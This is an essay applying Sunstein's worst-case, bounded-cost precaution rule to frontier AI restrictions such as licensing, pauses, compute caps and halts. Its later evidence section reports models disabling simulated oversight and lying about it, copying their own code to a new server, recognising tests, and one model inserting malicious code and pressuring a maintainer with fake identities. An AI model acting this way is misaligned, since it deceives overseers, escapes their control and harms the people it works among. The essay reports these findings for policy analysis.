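# Worst-Case Precaution at Bounded Cost, Applied to the Regulation of Frontier AI

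## The worst-case rule, unknown probabilities and the AI measures in question

Worst-case precaution at bounded cost is a proposal for handling a technology that might cause a catastrophe when nobody can say how likely that is. A government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if the precaution is not itself catastrophic or ruinously expensive. A precaution here is any measure that prevents or softens a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the proposal from work by the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) suggests that such reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence, as well as to pandemics, nuclear energy and terrorism.

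### Expected value and the maximin rule

The proposal departs from cost-benefit analysis, the method regulators ordinarily use. They estimate a rule's costs and benefits, usually in money, and adopt the rule if the benefits are larger. Sunstein (2015) says in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the purpose is for agencies to act on knowledge of likely consequences rather than on hunches or pressure from interest groups.

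Consequences are rarely certain, so the standard way to value an option is by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The expected value of the gamble is 0.01 × (−$1,980) + 0.99 × $0, or −$19.80, so the gamble is better by twenty cents on this measure. Most people would still pay the $20. They dislike a small chance of a large loss more than its expected value warrants, which is also why they buy insurance.

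This kind of calculation still counts improbable disasters. A one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of one death, and Sunstein thinks a danger of that size deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money. But the method needs a probability, or at least a rough estimate of one. Around 2001 the United States government was deciding whether to tighten the limit on arsenic in drinking water, at a cost of a little over $200 million a year. The stricter limit might have saved as few as five lives a year, at about $40 million per life, or more than a hundred, at about $2 million per life. An official willing to spend $10 million to save a life would reject the rule if it saved five lives a year and adopt it if it saved more than a hundred.

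Under the maximin rule (short for "maximising the minimum"), one chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. The rule uses no probabilities and ignores every outcome except the worst one under each option.

Maximin is a foolish rule to follow when the chooser knows the probabilities. For example, suppose one gamble wins $2,000 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $6 in the remaining case, while another is equally likely to win or lose $5. The first has an expected value of just under $1,998, and the second has an expected value of zero. Maximin still requires choosing the second, because losing $5 is less bad than losing $6.

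If nobody knows the probabilities, the case against maximin is weaker, because the $6 loss might be the likely result. But the chooser still gives up a possible $2,000 to avoid losing one extra dollar, which looks like a bad trade at almost any odds. So unknown probabilities are not enough to make the rule sensible. Whether it is sensible also depends on how much worse the worst case is and how much the chooser gives up to avoid it.

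In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he allows four exceptions. In two of them, the worst outcome is bad enough, given its probability, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour removing it anyway, so maximin adds nothing. A third concerns "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth covers outcomes to which regulators cannot assign any probability, and most of the argument about AI depends on this exception.

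### Four kinds of not knowing

People use "uncertain" for situations that call for quite different treatment. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between measurable and unmeasurable chances. Later writers have added distinctions on either side, but four terms are enough here.

A choice involves risk when the chooser knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Roulette is the pure case. A regulator who knows that an activity kills one in 100,000 participants is also dealing with risk.

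Under bounded uncertainty, an analyst knows the range within which a probability lies but has no grounds for preferring any figure in that range. For example, the analyst might know only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. Sunstein treats bounded uncertainty as a matter of degree. A range from 1.99% to 2% is effectively risk, while a range from 1% to 99% gives the analyst hardly any information.

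Under Knightian uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them. Sunstein borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, will give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number. An event's probability may be impossible to estimate because the event is new and will not recur, because it depends on parts of a system that interact in ways no one can foresee, or because too many factors affect it.

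Under ignorance, the chooser cannot even list the possible outcomes. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s were in this position. They did not consider damage to the ozone layer, even as an unlikely outcome, and chemists did not identify the possibility until the 1970s. The maximin rule cannot help someone in this position, because a person must be able to name a worst case before comparing it with another.

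John Maynard Keynes arrived at a similar distinction in the same year as Knight, and independently of him. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, stresses Keynes's view that probabilities often have no numerical value, and argues that one can handle such probabilities as intervals, which is close to what bounded uncertainty means here. Sunstein dates the lines that people usually quote from Keynes to 1921, but they come from his February 1937 article *The General Theory of Employment*. In it, Keynes contrasts roulette with matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, about which he writes, "We simply do not know."

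Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they usually do so as if they knew the probabilities. He described three habits that let them do this, and Sunstein illustrates each with a modern hazard. People assume that the future will resemble the past, and so conclude that artificial intelligence will not bring horrific harm because earlier technologies did not. They trust market prices, for instance when they judge the danger of climate change by the value of coastal property. Or they adopt what most other people seem to believe, such as a common guess about the chance of a pandemic. Keynes thought poorly of all three, so it is worth checking whether a confident probability in an argument about AI came from one of them.

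A more formal way to fill the gap is the principle of insufficient reason, under which a chooser without information treats every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein considers it essentially arbitrary, and the probabilities do depend on how the outcomes are listed. Someone who lists two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, gets a 50% chance of catastrophe. If they then divide "no catastrophe" into good, middling and poor results, the figure falls to 25%, although they have learned nothing new.

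Regulators can often decide whether a measure is worthwhile even when they know only the range of its possible benefits. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is justified wherever in that range the benefits fall, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to ban a new technology with costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. The method fails when the ranges of costs and benefits overlap and nobody can assign probabilities within them. Sunstein's example is a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of exceptionally serious possible harms, none of which has a known probability. Regulators in that position cannot calculate whether the benefits outweigh the harms, so some of them will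 find maximin attractive.

### The strong precautionary principle and its paralysis

Lawmakers were acting on unproved harms well before anyone proposed a cost-limited maximin rule. West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s rested on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a forerunner of the precautionary principle, and by 2003, according to Sunstein, versions of the principle appeared in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ greatly in what they demand. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepts this weak version and regards it as close to a truism. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

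The strong precautionary principle, as Sunstein defines it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and even if regulation would be expensive. A claim of risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility to create a presumption in favour of stringent controls.

Sunstein's basic objection to the strong principle is that it gives no guidance at all. Most decisions carry risks on every side, so the principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. He also finds some truth in the complaint that a government following it would bankrupt itself guarding against remote dangers, but he notes that an impoverished future is a danger too, so the principle should require precautions against it.

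In Sunstein's examples, the principle condemns both the government's action and the alternative. A ban on nuclear power guards against reactor accidents, but the country that adopts it may burn more coal, which harms health and warms the climate. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but delays effective ones for patients who need them. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a costly arsenic standard would force some local water systems to close and drive their customers to private wells with more arsenic. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein doubts that the relocation did more good than harm to health, given the anxiety, depression and suicides that go with such an upheaval.

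If that is right, we need to explain why so many people find the principle useful. Sunstein argues that they look at only some of the risks. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, tend to trust nature over new technology, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. When they overlook the other risks, the principle seems to give guidance. The same can happen with AI, where someone who considers only the harm a powerful new model might do will conclude that precaution requires a ban. But Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and safety, and someone who considers only those losses will conclude that precaution forbids the ban.

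The paralysis objection is strong against a principle that any plausible risk can trigger. It is weaker if only catastrophes count, because many options, and many of the side effects of regulation, then fall below the threshold. Maximin avoids the objection completely. Applied properly, it compares the worst outcomes of every option, including a ban and doing nothing, and selects the least bad, so it always gives an answer. But it ignores cost. It favors an enormously expensive precaution even if the worst case with it is only slightly better than the worst case without it. In 2003 Sunstein offered no replacement for the precautionary principle and asked only that regulators consider all the risks at once. In later work he added a condition on cost to worst-case reasoning to address this problem.

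### The measures under examination

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" sets them apart from systems that do one job, such as reading X-rays, and the models that count as frontier change as developers release better ones. Developers make a model by training it, a process in which specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers over a vast quantity of data. The amount of calculation this takes, which people in the field call compute, is one of the things a government can try to limit. Proposals for restricting frontier AI take many forms, and four of them cover most of the range:

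- Licensing is a rule that a developer must have official permission, or meet set safety conditions, before training or releasing a model.
- A temporary pause is a halt to some AI development for a fixed time or until a scheduled review.
- A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model.
- An indefinite halt is a prohibition on building more capable AI that has no end date and that governments lift only if stated conditions come about.

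Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can make a worst-case argument for any of these four measures, since each might make the catastrophe less likely or less severe. But the measures differ greatly in how much they restrict. Developers with a licence can keep building, and those under a pause can resume work when it ends. Under a cap, developers can still train systems below the limit. An indefinite halt gives up the benefits of more capable systems for as long as it lasts. Sunstein sees serious problems for maximin where removing the worst case would be very costly or risky, would eliminate large benefits, or would create uncertain risks of its own. Any of the four measures could have these problems to some degree. Which of them sacrifice little enough for worst-case reasoning to justify them?

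## What the bounded-cost rule says and how it was derived

### Rawls's three conditions

The idea that worst-case reasoning makes sense only when it sacrifices little comes from John Rawls's work on justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that people in this imagined situation, which he called the original position, would choose the set of principles whose worst place was least bad.

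Rawls knew that maximin was an unusual way to choose, and he thought it plausible only in a situation with three features:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gaining anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

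The first condition rules out the chooser's main alternative, calculating expected values. The second concerns what the chooser gives up for safety, since people who want nothing above the minimum lose nothing by settling for it. The third gives the chooser a reason to worry about the worst case. Sunstein compares a choice that meets these conditions to a gamble that nobody has a reason to take, because one can lose but cannot really win.

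Rawls said that the three conditions work best together, and that the case for maximin is clearest when all of them hold to the highest degree. He claimed little for maximin in other situations and called it a rule of thumb.

### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

*A core precautionary principle* (Gardiner, 2006) applied Rawls's conditions, which came from the theory of justice, to environmental policy. The precautionary principle was popular at the time, but it had no agreed definition and no criteria for putting it into practice.

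In his example, you choose between two options. Under option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. Under option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin compares the worst results and selects B, because a slap on the wrist is better than being shot. The example meets all of Rawls's conditions because you do not know how likely the shooting is, the extra $50 matters little to you, and being shot is unacceptable.

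Changing any one of these facts makes the answer less obvious. Sunstein supposes that A pays out with a probability of 99.99999%, which leaves one chance in ten million of being shot, and that B is equally likely to bring the slap. A might then look better. If the probabilities remain unknown but the prize under A is a cure for your child's fatal illness, many parents would choose A, even though maximin still selects B.

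Gardiner's principle is that society should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold. He also requires the worst case to be realistic enough to be a credible threat. Without such a threshold, anyone could defeat any proposal by inventing a catastrophe it might cause.

Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, and the damage might be catastrophic. He conceded that stabilising emissions would be expensive, but thought the world economy could manage the expense, especially compared with what climate change might cost. This is looser than Rawls's condition that the chooser hardly cares about what they give up, since Gardiner's society cares a good deal about the expense but can afford it. Most real arguments for precaution, including those about AI, rely on Gardiner's looser condition.

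He also thought there was a reasonable case for applying the principle to genetically modified crops. Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983, assuming that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. Sunstein now considers both examples badly out of date and sees them as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

### The triviality objection

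If we read Rawls's second condition literally, the rule is almost impossible to dispute. People who can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for one dollar should pay it. Or suppose two policies could each give everyone a wonderful life, but the first risks horrible lives for everyone, while the second risks slightly less wonderful lives for two people. We don't need a theory to choose the second. Policy disputes are rarely this simple, because precautions usually cost money and carry risks of their own.

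Sunstein finds it implausible that governments could care little or nothing about what they would lose by following maximin in climate policy. They would have to spend a great deal immediately, energy prices would almost certainly rise, and unemployment and poverty would probably rise too. Removing the worst case for every possible pandemic might require people to stay at home day after day. Strict rules on genetically modified food might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

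Keeping the second condition therefore leaves a sound rule that applies to hardly anything, while dropping it leaves plain maximin, which requires any sacrifice, however large, for a slightly better worst case. The bounded-cost rule is meant to fall between these two by allowing precautions whose costs are significant but not unlimited.

### Two questions about size

Sunstein replaces the second condition with two questions, which he credits to Elster. How bad is the worst case compared with the other bad outcomes? And what exactly does the chooser lose by following maximin? Both are about the size of outcomes, so regulators can often answer them roughly even when they have no idea of the probabilities.

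He illustrates them with a choice between two options. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better. That is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor annoyance and the difference between 10 and 15 is a great improvement, but maximin is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

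Simple arithmetic shows how much these two readings differ. Assume that the numbers measure what each outcome is worth, that each option has only its two outcomes, and that the bad outcome is equally likely under both. The options then have the same expected value when the chance of the bad outcome is 5/6, or about 83%. This is the break-even probability, and the safer option is better only above it. Now suppose that the second option's worst outcome is a death, and change its value from −6 to −600. The break-even probability falls to 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. A regulator who cannot estimate the chance of disaster may still be sure that it is below 83%, but may be unable to say that it is below 0.8%.

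Sunstein also gives a regulatory version. Compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst. Maximin requires the ban. But if these are the only two outcomes, the ban has the higher expected value only when the chance of the loss is above 99.5%. In a case like this he would consider the opposite rule, maximax, under which one chooses the option with the best possible outcome. He thinks maximax is attractive when the options have similar downsides and one has a vastly better upside.

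The result is a crude cost-benefit analysis that uses the magnitudes of the outcomes but not their probabilities. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than the worst case under the other, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following maximin does not bring extremely significant losses.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) expresses a similar comparison in algebra, for the harder situation in which a regulator cannot list everything that might happen. The regulator has a safe action, f, and an action with possible nasty surprises, e. The regulator lists the foreseeable states of the world and adds one residual state, r, which stands for everything else. Each state has a weight for how fully it belongs among the possibilities, and the weight on the residual state is μ(r). If the regulator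 is maximising expected welfare, the safe action is preferable when

μ(r) × δ > D

Here δ is the smallest amount by which the safe action f could turn out better than e in the residual state, and D is the weighted welfare that the regulator gives up in the foreseeable states by choosing f. For example, if D is 40 and δ is 500, f is the better choice once the weight on the residual state exceeds 0.08. If D is 400 instead, the weight has to exceed 0.8.

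The paper gives a second version of the rule for regulators who want to minimise their greatest regret, meaning the largest gap between what they got and what they could have had. In that version, δ is the largest amount by which f could turn out better. This change matters a great deal for catastrophes, because if a regulator sets no upper limit on how bad a surprise could be, any positive weight on surprises will justify any finite sacrifice, and the cost of the precaution no longer affects the decision. Treating extinction as infinitely bad has this effect.

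### Three limits on cost

People can agree that the cost of a precaution should have a limit but disagree about what that limit should be. Sunstein's writing on the subject supports at least three limits, and a measure can satisfy one while violating another.

One limit is that the precaution should not itself be a catastrophe. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, warns that eliminating a worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. Maximin guards against this only in part, by counting the precaution's own worst outcome. It would still select a precaution that was certain to halve incomes around the world if that removed an uncertain chance of human extinction, because extinction is worse than worldwide poverty. The bounded-cost condition rules out that precaution.

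Maximin can also leave too little money for other problems. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards whose probabilities are unknown. It also faces an equal number of hazards that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of between 1% and 90%. The society can remove any hazard at a high price, though no single payment would be catastrophic. Under maximin, it would start with the potential catastrophes. After paying to remove even one of them, it might have nothing left to spend on an extremely bad hazard that has a 90% chance of occurring, and it could end up in real poverty.

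If removing each catastrophic hazard cost, hypothetically, 3% of a country's annual income, the country could afford to remove one. Removing ten would take 30% of its income, and removing thirty-four in a year would take more than its entire income. Yet each payment would look acceptable to officials who examined it separately. So a defender of a costly precaution against AI should be able to say which other uncertain catastrophes deserve the same treatment, and what the whole list would cost.

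The remaining limit compares the loss with the harm that the precaution prevents. Giving up 3% of national income is a small sacrifice if it removes a danger of national collapse, but a very large one if the worst case is a loss of 4%. Most people probably mean this comparison when they call a precaution proportionate. This limit is the weakest when the feared outcome is human extinction, because almost any loss looks small by comparison. The limits on self-inflicted catastrophe and on neglect of other dangers then have to provide most of the restraint on precautions.

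Even a measure that respects all of these limits may be a bad choice. To compare losses, regulators must judge roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, and Sunstein admits that they may be unable to. They may find it hard to compare the deaths in a pandemic with the losses from an enormous programme to control it. Precautions also tend to have diminishing returns and rising costs, which he treats as a warning against doing everything possible to eliminate a worst case. The first tenth of a programme might remove half the danger and the last tenth hardly any, so regulators should apply the test to each step as well as to the whole programme.

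He adds that regulators should also look at the best cases, since a new technology may promise what he calls miracles. He reserves strong precautions for situations in which it is imprudent to wait and learn more. The 2006 article has a separate principle on this question for irreversible harms, which is about paying to keep an option open.

### From environmental law to AI

The cost limits became more prominent as the rule developed. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (Sunstein 2005) mainly defends cost-benefit analysis, with qualifications, one of which is that regulators without probabilities "might do well to follow the maximin principle". Sunstein hoped this would lead to a narrower and more refined precautionary principle.

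Later that year, Sunstein (2005) named the narrower version the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*. He proposed it for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, with global warming as his main example. He distinguished these risks from irreversible harms and from lesser risks that call for a margin of safety.

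Two 2006 articles renamed the rule the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Both justify it partly by the distinction between risk and uncertainty, and partly by the claim that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds the political reason that officials may delay a precaution without justification when they would bear its costs immediately and its benefits would arrive only in the distant future.

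These foundations support different arguments. If the problem is that people neglect expected value, the remedy is to calculate it properly, which requires a probability. That calculation is impossible if no probability exists, so something like maximin is needed instead. Someone who cites the 2006 principle in a debate about AI could mean either argument, and the evidence they need to provide depends on which one they mean.

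In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) warned against two opposite reactions to possible disasters, panic and utter neglect. In *Maximin* (2020), he was more doubtful about the maximin rule and saw the difficulty in precautions that impose very high costs or eliminate very large gains. He sounds more favourable in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), where he argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. The 2020 and 2021 positions are compatible, since both confine maximin to special cases, but quoting either selectively would misrepresent his view.

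The 2024 article draws on this earlier work. It contains two remarks about AI that are hard to reconcile. When discussing triviality, Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". At the end, he says that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of genuine catastrophe, including from AI, is unknown, and he accepts ("well, so be it") that we may take too many precautions as a result.

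One can partly reconcile them. The closing remark applies only to genuine catastrophes for which waiting would be imprudent, and it makes strong measures reasonable rather than obligatory. It also follows several pages on the importance of what a precaution sacrifices. The natural reading is that Sunstein will tolerate some excess among precautions whose costs are bounded. But the article gives no figure or formula for deciding when the loss of AI's benefits becomes too great, and he acknowledges that in the hardest cases someone has to make a judgement that decision theory cannot supply. Supporters and opponents of a severe restriction on AI can therefore both quote the article accurately without settling their dispute.

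### Does maximin assume infinite risk aversion?

Economists criticized Rawls's use of maximin soon after he published it. Richard Musgrave argued in 1974 that people would choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk. He wrote that even when the stakes are high, people may want to accept a slightly lower guaranteed minimum in return for larger possible gains.

Sunstein illustrates the objection with two options. Option A has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects B because its worst outcome is slightly less bad than A's, even though almost nobody would want B.

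He replies that the example gives the probabilities, and the case for maximin applies only when there are none. Someone who avoids a danger of unknown probability might still accept a one-in-a-million danger. He grants that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know only that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, unqualified maximin could still oblige them to remove the danger at any cost.

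The reply answers the charge of infinite risk aversion but does not fully answer Musgrave's complaint, because plain maximin still forbids trading even a tiny part of the guaranteed minimum for an enormous possible gain. The bounded-cost rule handles the complaint better because it lets regulators accept a slightly worse worst case when the alternative is to give up something very valuable.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution on different grounds. People can give worst cases extra weight because they dislike unknown probabilities, which theorists call ambiguity aversion, or they can give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known, which the paper calls risk-avoidance. The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and that such views can be modified to give more weight to worst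 cases without ignoring everything else. If this is right, a case for precaution about AI could still hold after good probability estimates became available. Sunstein's version could not hold in the same form, because maximin loses its main justification once the probabilities are known.

### What people choose

Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer (1992) that offer some evidence about how people balance a guaranteed minimum against larger gains. They asked participants to choose a principle for distributing goods and services. Most rejected maximising average welfare, and most also rejected Rawls's principle, under which inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. They preferred to maximise the average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum.

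The bounded-cost rule similarly gives special protection against the worst outcomes while letting other values count. But the participants were dividing goods among people, while regulators of a dangerous technology are choosing among uncertain futures for everyone. Sunstein claims only indirect support from the result.

He also mentions survey evidence that people who lack probabilities tend to treat every outcome as equally likely. In his numerical example, such a person would value the first option at 2.5 (the average of 10 and −5) and the second at 4.5 (the average of 15 and −6), and so would choose the second, whereas maximin chooses the first. Neither finding shows what a rational regulator ought to do, and he warns that people's intuitions may reveal little about rationality. But the findings suggest that officials who apply plain maximin should not assume that the public reasons the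 same way.

### Does precaution have a core?

The philosopher Mariam Thalos objects to reducing precaution to a rule at all. In *There is no core to precaution* (2009), she denies that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions about the central cases, and she describes a handful of precautionary practices from navigation that together capture them better. Each practice suits a different stage, from first meeting a dilemma to resolving it, and the practices can't be ranked by strength on a common scale.

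A captain whose ship enters fog, for example, might slow down, post a lookout, sound the horn, stay well clear of charted rocks and, if things get worse, anchor. It would be odd to sort these into strong and weak versions of precaution, and maximin would not help much with most of them.

Thalos's argument is a serious objection to Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution. It is less damaging to the bounded-cost rule, because Sunstein presents the rule as suitable for some situations, not as a definition of precaution. The rule helps a government choose among options it has already identified. But, as Thalos points out, a government also has to notice dangers, gather information and devise better options. A proposal that fails the bounded-cost test may simply be the wrong precaution for the stage events have reached.

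### Is it enough to be cost-effective?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) attribute a much weaker condition to Sunstein in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life oblige states under international law to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI. Some critics who say that AI's certain benefits outweigh its speculative dangers rely, they note, on Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*. They reply that Sunstein does not ask for cost-benefit analysis where there is a risk of catastrophe, and "merely argues that cost-effective responses be employed".

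A policy is cost-effective if it achieves a given aim at the lowest cost, even if the aim isn't worth that cost. If an indefinite halt were the only way to eliminate the danger from advanced AI, it would also be the least expensive way, and therefore cost-effective no matter how much it cost. The bounded-cost condition would still require a government to consider whether that cost was too great.

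Druzin and colleagues are right that Sunstein supports an Anti-Catastrophe Principle and does not insist on a full cost-benefit calculation where the probabilities are missing, but "merely" misdescribes his position. In the first of his 2006 articles, he says that removing a worst case can do more harm than good. *Maximin* treats very high costs and lost gains as the central difficulty, and the 2024 article makes the size of the loss one of its two main questions. Even in the review essay from the same year as *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein says that regulators with no sense of both costs and benefits would be making "a stab in the dark".

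The difference affects what Druzin and colleagues' argument can justify. They conclude that Sunstein's principle would support some regulatory intervention against AI's existential risk before the evidence is conclusive, and the bounded-cost rule may well support inexpensive measures. But they also suggest that states should not authorise AI products until developers fully understand the possible harms, including any existential threat. They acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof in this way does not yet have enough international support. It could also keep products off the market for a very long time, and its defenders would have to show that this loss was tolerable.

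### The test as a checklist

Someone who wants to apply the rule to a proposed restriction, or to check another person's use of it, can work through these questions:

1. What is the worst outcome under each option, including the restriction itself and doing nothing?
2. Is the catastrophe that the restriction addresses a credible threat?
3. Is its probability unknown, or known only within a wide range? If a usable estimate exists, compare expected values instead.
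4. How much less bad is the worst case with the restriction than without it?
5. What would the restriction sacrifice, in money, in lost benefits and in new dangers?
6. Would that sacrifice be catastrophic in itself, use up what society needs for more pressing problems, or be extreme in comparison with the harm prevented? If the answer to any of these is yes, the restriction fails the bounded-cost condition.
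7. Could a milder measure remove most of the danger, or would it be prudent to wait and learn more first?

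## Judging whether an AI catastrophe is credible and its probability unknown

Before counting costs, someone who wants to apply the bounded-cost rule to an AI catastrophe has to show that the catastrophe is a credible threat and that its probability is unknown, or known only within a wide range. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Evidence that makes a catastrophe more credible usually also helps in estimating its probability. Someone who insists that nobody knows anything about the probability may struggle to explain why this danger deserves more attention than an alien invasion.

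### How plausible does a worst case have to be?

Gardiner asks that the outcomes under consideration be "realistic" in some appropriate sense, but he gives no figure. The credible-threat threshold requires only a judgement that the probability is above some low level, and people can often be sure of that without being able to say more. A doctor who sees a new infection may not know whether it kills one patient in three or one in fifty, and still be certain that it kills more than one in a billion.

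The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Some institutions already work this way. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. Price concludes that those who dismiss a catastrophic risk carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who take it seriously. He was replying to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) fearmongering. He says the editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as that dismissal required.

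Price notes that NASA's managers told the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats that accident rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we might accept from a technology that threatens the species.

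This is good advice about what to watch, but it makes a poor filter for maximin, because the bar can fall so low that everything clears it. Suppose we set the bar by holding expected deaths constant. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a crew of seven is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives. For eight billion people, the same expected loss corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody could show that even a very implausible route to extinction is less likely than that. The low bar would also admit every far-fetched disaster that a restriction on AI might cause, so the regulator would again face the paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle.

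Price's bar is for giving a risk attention, which takes little effort. Maximin can require expensive action, so it needs a stricter test, and in practice that test has to be qualitative. One question is whether the people who fear the catastrophe can describe the steps that lead to it. Another is whether anyone has observed any of those steps, even in a weak form. An invented catastrophe can usually pass the first test but not the second. It also matters whether specialists take the danger seriously, particularly those who have nothing to gain from doing so.

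### What has anyone observed?

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest review of the evidence on AI. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

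Loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, that tend to use that ability, and that people deploy where they have the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues report some laboratory evidence on the first two conditions. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. In another experiment, a model copied what researchers presented as its own code to a new server. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

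On the other hand, models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control, and that there was insufficient evidence to determine whether their present behaviour would lead to it. But their evidence dated from before December 2025. One reason they gave was that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) failed on long tasks, and agents have since become much better at those. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been purely theoretical until that year.

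In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with internet access on and misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The incident shows that a model can deceive real people in pursuit of a task without being told to. It does not establish how often this would happen in ordinary use, or that a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also reviewed other incidents from 2026 and found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

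Separate evidence concerns misuse by people. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out from their tests that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

AI catastrophes seem credible enough to pass a qualitative threshold, because people have described how they might happen, researchers have seen weak versions of some of the steps, and some experts are worried. But each catastrophe has to be judged separately, since evidence about biological weapons does not make an AI takeover more credible, or vice versa. Anyone who argues for a restriction should therefore name the catastrophe it is meant to prevent and give the evidence for that one.

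### Surveys and forecasts of catastrophe

If the threat is credible, the next question is whether anyone has a usable estimate of its probability. Many estimates exist. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not specify AI as the cause, and the respondents mostly work on preventing such disasters.

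The audience at a public event at Harvard gave even higher figures for AI alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, the median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The respondents had chosen to attend. The question also included a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers.

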